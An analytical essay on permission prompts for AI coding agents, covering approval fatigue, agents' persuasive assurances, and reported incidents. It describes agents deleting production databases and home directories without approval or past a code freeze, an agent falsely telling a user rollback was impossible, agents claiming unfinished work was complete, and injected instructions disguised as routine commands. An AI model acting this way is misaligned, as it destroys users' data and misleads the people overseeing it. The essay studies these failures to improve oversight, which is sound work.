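The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command for deleting old build files, 45% of the time. 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so without blocking more than one in five of the safe commands. A developer who behaved like this at work would get little use out of her agent, and as Wauters acknowledges, real threats are rare in ordinary work.

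### Approval rates and base rates

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving reflexively.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether someone is reading the requests. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, and each approves 970. The careful one refuses all 10 bad requests, plus 20 good ones because she would rather do the job another way. The careless one approves every bad request without noticing and refuses 30 good ones on a whim.

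| | Good requests approved | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved | Bad requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 970 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 97% |
| Careless developer | 960 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 97% |

One of them has stopped every harmful action and the other has stopped none, yet their approval rates are identical. More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *m* the share of bad requests that the user approves, and *f* the share of good requests that she refuses. Then

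approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b* × *m*

The user's skill at catching bad requests affects only *m*, which is multiplied by *b*. If one request in a thousand is bad, going from catching none of them to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Small changes in how often people refuse harmless requests would hide that difference. Testing whether users read the prompts therefore requires knowing how they responded to the bad requests. Anthropic's experiment provided this information by planting a bad request.

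The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, or the agents may have begun proposing better commands. The mix of people who see prompts may also have changed, since those who dislike prompts most may no longer see many. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, where almost nothing needs approval, and the share of users with handwritten allow rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

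Anthropic makes a better argument by comparing permission requests with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. People who use coding agents therefore do not approve everything. The difference also fits the idea that they read requests when these are infrequent and they are asked for an opinion.

But people reject plans and commands for different reasons. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design or wants to add something, and rejecting a draft is a normal way to get a better one. She has far fewer reasons of this kind to reject `npm test`. A plan also arrives before the work begins, when it is easy to change direction, and users who ask for plans have shown that they want to review them. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% may reflect inattention, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

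### The cost of reading every prompt

Anthropic says the prompts have developers making "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide with a short description and 38.6 seconds with the full log. At those speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the description or 64 minutes with the log. The real total would probably be higher, because these times don't include opening a script to see what it does or returning to the interrupted work.

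Few people keep up that pace. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, describes a study in which people went from spending about 15 seconds on a repeated message to spending 2 within three exposures. At two seconds each, 100 prompts take a little over three minutes. A developer who skims them saves about an hour a day compared with one who reads the log each time.

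Whether the hour is well spent depends on what reading prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *g* the amount by which careful reading raises the chance of catching a dangerous one, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *t* the extra time that reading takes. Leaving everything else aside, reading pays when

*p* × *g* × *L* > *t*

Reading a request alongside the log instead of skimming takes about 36 extra seconds (0.01 hours). Suppose it raises the chance of catching a dangerous request by 50 percentage points. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, reading is worth the time only when approving a dangerous request would lose more than 200 hours of work on average. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold drops to 20 hours. These probabilities are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate the real ones for her own work.

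By this reasoning, one person with limited time does best to skim most requests and carefully read the few that could do serious damage.

That policy depends on spotting at a glance which requests need careful reading. `./reset.sh staging-2` looks like a routine command. Anyone who sorts requests by appearance will approve dangerous ones that look routine, and an attacker who planted the instruction behind a request has every reason to make the request look routine.

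The calculation also changes if the loss falls on someone else. The database belonged to Marta's whole team, so although she may fairly waive her own protection by not reading, she can't waive her colleagues'. If she weighs only the hours she would lose herself, she will read less than they would want.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found little sign that developers skip prompts because they are careless people. If they did, those who review code carefully should be noticeably better at reading prompts. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 65 of the 97 other developers who answered (67%). The difference could easily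 be chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the careful reviewers.

A developer can review a list of changes to finished code when it suits her and return to it later. A permission prompt interrupts her other work, and she has to predict the effects of an action that hasn't happened and may leave no trace in the code. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected these lists of changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. They suggest that the list gives people something concrete to check.

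The 61% figure calls for caution because it counts every developer who often skipped close review for at least one of the survey's seven types of action. The researchers point out that skipping close review may be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and responses that looked careless.

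The share of developers who often approved requests without close review varied by type of action. It was lowest, at 21%, for requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, and highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, external services or connected tools. This variation looks more like judgement than pure reflex, since developers approving out of habit would presumably treat every request alike.

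The judgement may still be misplaced. Claude Code doesn't normally ask before reading a project file, so if the file contains an access key, the network request may be the only prompt before the key reaches a stranger's server, and developers examine network requests least.

Developers who knew about the dangers did not review actions more closely. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the aware group (95% confidence interval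 1.32 to 5.78).

The survey doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because it captured a single moment and can't establish which came first. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may pay less attention to approvals because they watch the agent's output and interrupt when something looks wrong. The two answers could also be linked because some respondents tend to tick many boxes, although the researchers found some patterns that count against this.

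Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. If developers weighed the effort of reading against the potential loss, this group should read the most, because its potential losses are largest. Perhaps they rely on other safeguards, such as a test environment cut off from the live system, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers skim only when little is at stake.

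The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* couldn't test whether users check prompts less carefully as prompts accumulate within a session, so the paper leaves this as a hypothesis for later work. Of the respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, but self-reports are a poor measure of habituation because users who stop noticing what prompts contain often don't realize they have stopped. This also limits what a warning about approval fatigue could achieve, since it would more easily reach developers who have decided not to read prompts than those who believe they still read them.

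## Persuasion: when a confident agent replaces the user's own check

A developer can read everything on the screen and still approve the wrong action, because some of the text is the agent's argument for approving it. The assurance from Marta's agent contained no information about what the script did, but it made opening the script seem unnecessary.

An agent persuades a user, in the sense used here, when its wording or confidence moves her to approve without improving her ability to tell good requests from bad. It informs her when it tells her something that helps her decide, such as "this script also deletes the `photos` folder". It makes an honest error when it states something false that its evidence seemed to support. Deception requires an aim to produce a false belief. It is often hard to tell whether a language model has such an aim, but an attacker who plants instructions for the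 agent can. Honest errors and deceptions can both persuade, and so can a true but uninformative remark, such as "this is the standard approach". In 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wrongly told a user that he couldn't recover a deleted database, and he had the same reason to check the claim whether it was an error or a deception.

### Telling persuasion from information

Suppose an agent upgrading a company's database asks a developer for permission to delete a table called `old_sessions`. It writes, "I've confirmed that nothing uses this table, and the upgrade can't finish while it exists. Removing it is safe." The agent searched only the repository it was working in and found nothing that used the table. It would have written the same message even if a billing program in a separate repository read the table on the last day of each month.

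A developer who approves because of the message will approve both deletions. If the agent had instead written the less reassuring "I found no references in this repository, and I haven't searched any others," she would have known to check other repositories. The developer at the first company might have checked for a minute and then approved, while the developer at the second would have found the billing program.

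So the test is whether, over many requests, the agent's account makes users better at separating sound requests from unsound ones, or only readier to approve. If *f* is again the share of good requests a user refuses and *m* the share of bad requests she approves, then

discrimination = (1 − *f*) − *m*

This is 100 percentage points for someone who approves every good request and no bad ones, and zero for someone who approves both equally often. The figures in the table are invented.

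| What users see | Sound requests approved | Unsound requests approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| The command and a confident assurance | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| The command and an account they can check | 90% | 15% | 75 points |

Both accounts make users approve more of the sound requests, but only the one they can check also makes them approve fewer unsound ones.

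An agent's assurance can raise the overall share of correct decisions even while it leads users to approve more unsound requests. If one request in a hundred is unsound, users who see only the command decide correctly 79.8% of the time, and users who also see the assurance do so 94.4% of the time. Their accuracy rises because they refuse fewer harmless requests, but they also approve 70% of unsound requests instead of 40%. A company that measured only accuracy in ordinary use would conclude that the assurance had helped.

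In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, discrimination was 36.7 points with the short description and 61.7 with the consent ledger. The interfaces varied the facts on the screen, not the agent's arguments, so the study shows what informing users can achieve but does not measure the effect of persuasion.

### Why a confident account wins approval

A colleague who explains something clearly and without hesitation usually understands it, because people find it hard to explain what they don't understand. A language model can write equally polished prose without that understanding, so its fluency is a much weaker sign of competence. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) warns that flaws in generated code are hard to detect when the code is "fluent, idiomatic, and produced with confidence". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers often encountered plausible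 but incorrect output, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

An agent's explanation doesn't reliably help users catch its mistakes. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Hossain and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as showing that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the output easier to check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), summarising the same line of research, reports that explanations can make people rely on an AI system more whether or not it is right, and that people also rely on it more when checking takes more effort. It adds that making people engage with the task before they see the system's answer reduces overreliance but requires more effort from them.

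This fits the two versions of the database message. "Nothing uses this table" is an explanation, but the developer would have to repeat the whole search to check it. If the message names the repository the agent searched, she knows what is left to search.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) provides the closest evidence from programming. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should always hold, such as that a refund never exceeds the price paid. In the paper's experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions of varying quality. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident when judging either kind. If they accepted every incorrect assertion they failed to identify, they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, only 23 percentage points less than the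 share of correct ones they accepted.

Explanations in ordinary language brought no overall benefit, and poor ones cut the odds of an accurate judgement by 42%, so a programmer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 47% of the time. They also raised the programmers' confidence, to an average of 3.99 out of 5. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is only moderately strong (p = 0.037), and judging an assertion isn't the same as approving a command. Still, higher confidence with lower accuracy is what one would expect if the explanations were persuading people instead of informing them.

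In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants accepted or rejected code changes with three levels of explanation from an AI reviewer. They trusted such tools more when given more explanation, but followed the recommendations most often when the explanation was moderate. The study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because it didn't compare correct recommendations with flawed ones.

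An agent's message can also change what the user thinks she is deciding. "The upgrade can't finish while it exists" presents deleting the table as part of an upgrade she has already chosen. She asks herself whether to continue, and may not ask whether the table has to go. If renaming the table would work as well, it could be that only the agent's chosen method requires the deletion. Alternatives like this seem to be fairly common, since 54% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened because an agent had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. If a developer wrongly believes she has no other option, that casts doubt on whether her approval is voluntary as well as informed.

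After a refusal, an agent may ask again with a new reason or a slightly different command, and it needs only one approval to go ahead. If a user has a 20% chance of approving each request, independently of her earlier answers, the chance that she approves at least one of five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real answers aren't independent, because a repeated request might make her more suspicious, or she might give in because she is tired of refusing. Asking again is reasonable if the agent has found new evidence or dealt with her objection. But if the fifth reason is no better than the first, her approval is poor evidence that she has changed her mind.

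Timing can add to the pressure. Suppose the agent has made six of the eight changes in the upgrade before it asks to delete the table, and the company's website won't work until the upgrade is finished. An hour earlier, the developer could have refused without leaving the website broken. The broken website is a good reason to continue, but she may also be influenced by the sunk-cost fallacy, where people carry on because of the effort they have already put in. A message that the work is "nearly done" appeals to both motives but gives her no information about the table.

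A deadline makes refusing even harder. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's output, and releasing it once it worked in a test. That paper also cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, whose 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. The claim that repeated asking and half-finished work cause bad approvals rests mostly on reasoning and on accounts like this developer's, so it is less well supported than the claim about explanations.

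### People working with a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice when an agent is working against them. Each of the 303 participants, recruited online, used an agent to complete three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email, booking travel, preparing a medical report, evaluating code and selecting a software library. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task so that it gave a misleading result or did something harmful. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

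With a single warning at the start, participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of tasks. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. These figures include "unsure" answers, so they overstate how often participants noticed a problem. Participants could say what had gone wrong in only 2.7% of tasks with the initial warning and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

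The alert helped most where checking was easy. For a cover letter, 6.3% of users noticed with the initial warning and 40% with the alert. For a web search, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel booking and from 9.3% to 15% for email. An interruption gives the user a reason to check, but she still has to compare the details, and the alert helped much less on tasks with many details. This agrees with the earlier research on the effort of checking.

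Technical expertise gave participants no visible advantage in noticing problems. When the agent recommended a malicious software library, none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of other participants. When it misjudged a candidate's code, 9.1% of the professionals noticed, compared with 13.5% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts examine the quality of what the agent produces but don't question how it got there. The groups were small, though, so these results don't establish that experts do worse.

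Active questioning seems to have helped a little. Participants who said they relied on their own judgement noticed a problem in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the whole sample. Those who trusted the agent less during a task were much more likely to notice a problem (23.2% compared with 7.0%). But noticing a problem would itself lower someone's trust, and the paper's analyses give conflicting results on whether people who began with less trust noticed more problems.

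A warning can reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the deception often trusted agents more afterward. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Similarly, a user might take permission prompts as a sign that somebody has made the agent safe.

The paper reports two different sets of sizes for the three warning groups, one with about 100 people in each and the other with 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits only the second set, so the figures for reminders and alerts are probably based on 60 people each. A bigger problem is that every task contained a deception, so the results don't show how often the alerts would have made people suspicious of honest work. The alerts may have helped people tell deceptive work from honest work, or only made them readier to report something odd. The study also measured whether participants noticed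 something wrong, not whether they would have approved the action. Someone who noticed nothing might still have refused a risky action, and someone who noticed something might have gone ahead.

### Debates, donations and commands

AI systems can be very persuasive when told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

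In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI system by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI systems provided. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human-length messages at human speed, the AI systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. Emphatic wording didn't explain the advantage, since the AI systems used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders. If that holds for coding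 agents, a long list of specific-sounding reasons may do more to win approval than a confident tone.

There are several reasons to doubt that these persuasion findings apply to coding agents. The researchers instructed their systems to persuade, while a developer instructs a coding agent to finish a task. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas developers answer many prompts in seconds. A developer can also open a script, run a test or search for a table, and these checks often give a definite answer, which arguments about public policy rarely have. Participants giving away part of a £1 bonus also had far less at stake than a developer risking a company's database.

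Other differences might make approvals easier to get. A user who has delegated a task already wants it finished, so the agent doesn't have to overcome any opposition. The effect also doesn't have to last. Ten months after a typical conversation, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a command can cause damage within a second of being approved. The experiments don't show which set of differences matters more.

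None of the studies described here directly tests persuasion by coding agents. A direct test would give developers sound and unsound commands in their own projects, with and without the agent's account, and measure how many of each they approved. The assertion experiment varied explanations but asked about lines of code, Hossain and colleagues recorded approvals but did not vary the agent's arguments, and Li and colleagues included no honest tasks. Kodathala and colleagues varied whether the approver received the agent's explanation, and found that an accurate display of the action gave no protection until they removed the explanation. But their approver was a simulation built to trust the agent's text, so the result shows what would happen to a user who trusted it, not how many users do.

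### When relying on the agent is justified

Users often need the agent's explanation, so removing it altogether would be a poor response. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* points out that developers who can't inspect the reasons for a suggestion may trust it too much or reject useful help because it seems too risky. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to test their work and "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". An interviewee for *Let the Agent Do It?* uses agents' explanations to inform his own decision. He asks why they want to delete a file and, even when the answer satisfies him, prefers to delete it himself.

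A more serious objection is that experienced people rightly rely on things they don't check. Nobody thinks a developer is careless for not inspecting her compiler's output every time she builds a program. If an agent has handled hundreds of similar requests well, she may have more reason to trust it than to trust her own quick reading of an unfamiliar command. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation.

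The objection is right about the record, but a good record and a confident message are separate pieces of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a request is bad after the assurance = odds before × P(assurance if bad) ÷ P(assurance if good)

Suppose one in 200 of an agent's requests is bad. If the agent writes "this is safe" about every action it proposes, bad requests are as likely to carry the assurance as good ones, so it doesn't change the odds. The developer's only reason for confidence is the record. If the agent instead left out the assurance for eight of every ten bad requests but kept it for all the good ones, only about 1 in 1,000 requests with the assurance would be bad, and she would be right to take it into account.

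Current agents are probably closer to the first case. An agent would not usually make a request it recognised as harmful, so the harmful requests that reach the user are mostly ones the agent has misjudged. Agents' other assurances are also unreliable. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

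A longer record of success justifies more trust in an agent. If an agent has had no failures in *n* comparable tasks, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate at about 3/*n*. Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 6%, and it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 31.8% of respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. Their own experience alone would rarely justify paying less attention to an action that could destroy important data, though other people's experience with the same agent could add to the evidence.

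Like any run of safe prompts, a good record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a different kind of action or behave after a prompt injection. The record is also useful only if the user would probably have found out about failures. A leaked access key may leave no trace in the project, so a developer could count the session that leaked it as a success.

Experienced users may already be adjusting sensibly. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the work instead of the prompts can catch a mistake that develops over several steps, but it can't catch an irreversible command in time.

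A developer who relies on an agent's good record can still give informed consent, provided she knows she is relying on it and roughly how much harm a mistake would do. If she has a tested backup of `old_sessions` and the agent has removed many similar tables without trouble, she can reasonably approve the deletion without searching the other repositories. If she has no backup, she has reason to find out which repositories the agent searched before it told her that nothing uses the table.

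## What users had been asked in reported coding-agent incidents

Experimenters can plant a dangerous request and count how many people approve it, but the evidence from outside experiments consists mostly of complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues on GitHub, where many software projects track bugs. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and any report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

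The researchers concluded that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions had run on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. Six reports presumably belong to both categories, since the two figures add up to 111. The typical user in the larger category had switched prompts off, usually to avoid interruptions, and so had approved automatic operation without ever seeing the harmful command. The researchers have no separate category for users who approve a readable prompt without reading it, although at least one of their reports describes this.

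These counts don't show how often approvals go wrong, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. If users worked without prompts in a quarter of all sessions, the 80 reports without prompts and 31 with them would mean that the rate of reports per session was nearly eight times as high without prompts. If users worked without prompts in four-fifths of sessions, the rate would be about a third lower without prompts. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show that Claude Code is riskier.

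Reporting is also uneven, since a developer who refuses a bad command usually carries on without reporting it. Some reports blame the wrong program. One user who accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved work later traced the problem to a separate tool of their own. The collection can show that a particular kind of failure happens and how it comes about, and the individual cases are more useful for this than the totals.

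### Actions nobody asked about

Press accounts of these incidents tend not to distinguish between two kinds of event. If an agent acts without asking, the user has approved nothing, and the fault is a lack of control over the agent. If the agent asks and the user approves something they have misunderstood, the approval is defective. Clearer wording in the request might prevent the second kind of event, but not the first.

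In the Replit incident of July 2025, the AI agent acted without asking the user for approval. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent on Replit's development platform. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during what he had designated a "code and action freeze". He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

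Lemkin had therefore asked for an approval step, but only in instructions to the model, and nothing in the platform made the agent wait. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the live data a business runs on), called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced fixes to separate development databases from production ones and to make changes easier to roll back. The first limits what an agent can do, and the second makes its actions easier to undo.

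Lemkin did have to decide afterwards whether to try a rollback, which the agent had told him was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The documentation described the rollback as affecting the "development environment", so a careful reader might still have wondered whether it applied to live data. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back. The agent's claim could easily have stopped him from checking, much as persuasion does. But the episode isn't direct evidence about approvals, because Lemkin was deciding whether to attempt a repair rather than approving an action.

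PocketOS lost its data even faster. In April 2026 its founder, lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. It took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated, which suggests that nobody had approved the deletion. He blames failures at both Cursor and Railway. Either could in principle have held the call until a person approved or rejected it.

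What the founder calls a confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as are the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" and the reasons agents give in advance. A log can establish which command ran, but not why the agent ran it.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Neither account describes anyone reading and approving a request to delete the environment. If Amazon is right, this was still a failure of control, because the human error was in setting the permissions.

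An instruction to wait can also drop out of the agent's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said that OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, began deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She said her inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and her instruction was lost in the process. This happened outside coding, but coding agents have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 28 reports in which instructions had fallen out of the agent's context and 38 in which the agent ignored them.

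Other users had chosen not to be asked. In *Cursor tried to wipe my computer*, a user describes an agent that was cleaning up files with auto-run on. It added the home directory to a deletion command, which wiped the desktop and the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. The user had arguably authorised the agent to delete unwanted files without asking, but that didn't cover the whole home directory. Some users thought prompts were on when they weren't. In one GitHub issue among the 290, a user complains that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor ran every shell command without asking, even though the permission mode required approval.

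### Reports that leave out the prompt

On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user wrote that Claude Code had deleted their Mac's entire home directory. According to Docker, which uses the story to promote its isolated environments for agents, the user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Willison (2025) quotes Claude, which later read the user's log and identified the command as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the home directory.

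It is unclear whether the user saw this command before it ran. If no prompt appeared, the case is not evidence about approval. A prompt would have shown the destructive argument, which a developer who knew the shell could have caught, so approval fatigue would be a likelier explanation than an uninformative prompt. But a user who didn't know what the tilde meant could have read the whole command and still suffered scope loss. Prompts were not necessarily off, since Docker also describes a deletion from October 2025 in which the user had not switched them off.

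Many reports don't say what the user had been asked. When IAmX complained on Cursor's forum in *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, someone replying had to ask which auto-run setting was on ("Ask", "Allowlist" or "Everything"). The setting determines whether Cursor failed to ask for confirmation, as the title suggests, or the user had told it not to ask.

In another Cursor case, an approval prompt would probably not have helped. The user in *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning* had asked for two repositories to be renamed and a release to be packaged as a zip file. The agent wrote a packaging script and ran it. By default, the script sent its output to the folder where the user kept daily notes and projects, and it emptied that folder before copying anything in. The user says this happened without "explicit consent". But the command named only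 the script, a source folder, the zip option and a version number. Unless the user had opened the script and noticed the default, they would have had no reason to think the command affected their notes, and their approval would not have been informed.

The report that an agent deleted 48,218 files in September 2026 relies on a Reddit post that has since been deleted. Without the post, there is no first-hand account of what the user had been asked, so the incident can't be used as evidence for or against approval prompts.

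### Users who said yes

*Approval only showing start of command* describes a user who kept private data on a new MacBook, so they set Codex to work inside its sandbox and ask whenever it needed to go outside it. The requests were for very simple commands that didn't seem to match what Codex was doing. The user investigated and found that the prompt showed only the part of the command before `&&`, which joins one command to another. Such a prompt might show `cd reports`, which only changes folder, and hide an upload that follows it.

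This is a very pure case of scope loss, because the user read what was on the screen and approved something else. The post is about the display, not about any damage. The case also shows that attention can help even when the prompt is bad, since only someone reading the requests would have noticed that they were too simple.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists two more users who gave approval. One was installing software packages with Google's Gemini CLI and clicked "allow always". The agent then deleted the contents of the home directory, including documents and downloads. The user was presumably thinking only about the installation, so this looks like scope loss through an approval that persisted. The other user was programming with Claude, which repeatedly used `rm -rf` to delete configuration files. This user admitted approving the command each time without reading the prompt,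 which is approval fatigue. Such admissions are rare in bug reports, perhaps because people would rather report a fault in the software than their own inattention.

Some complaints in the same list are about the prompt itself. In Claude Code, one permission dialog scrolled past the reasoning that led up to the request, and a notification meant for users away from the screen left out both the tool and the command. These are small cases of evidence loss. A keyboard shortcut for approving a request also submitted any half-typed message. In Cursor, a user reported that clicking "Reject" on proposed changes deleted the whole source file, even if the agent hadn't created it.

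The case of Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, is harder to classify. In early 2026 he asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and he agreed. It then deleted a folder holding 15 years of her photos, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Davidov recovered them through an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

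Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation, from Davidov's screenshot, that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder while reorganising the photos. Davidov's own post also mentions a renaming that went wrong. If so, his approval covered the "temporary files", but the photos were lost in a different step.

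Whether that makes the approval defective depends on what it covered. According to Anthropic's help page, as of June 2026, users must select "Allow" before Claude can perform "deletion tasks". If Cowork already worked this way and a single "Allow" covered later deletions, Davidov suffered scope loss, because he gave a general permission while thinking about temporary files. If the script's deletion should have triggered its own prompt, the problem was a missing request. The photos were also his wife's, so even his fully informed approval would have been a poor substitute for hers.

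### An expert who let the command run

The fullest account is Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. It describes how Grigorev, a developer, lost the platform behind his online courses on the night of 26 February 2026. Terraform, a tool he teaches, destroyed his data. It creates and removes cloud infrastructure such as servers and databases, and keeps a record of everything it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` removes everything in that record.

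Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website from a new computer. His state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, was still on the old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was doing this, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

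The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and the servers around it. AWS deleted the automated backups together with the database, which Grigorev hadn't known it would do. AWS found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

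Fortune (2026) traced the disaster to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That explains the duplicates, but it makes the rest sound like an accident the user had no part in, although by his own account he read a proposal to destroy something and let it go ahead.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, though, he says he was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts, so he didn't click to approve the command. His blog also refers to an "auto-approve" command. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but auto-approval skips that confirmation too. The two accounts differ slightly on his response. In the blog post, the agent states what it will do and he doesn't intervene, whereas in the interview it suggests the command and he thinks, "Let's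 nuke it," which is closer to consent. In both, he believed that only the duplicates would be destroyed.

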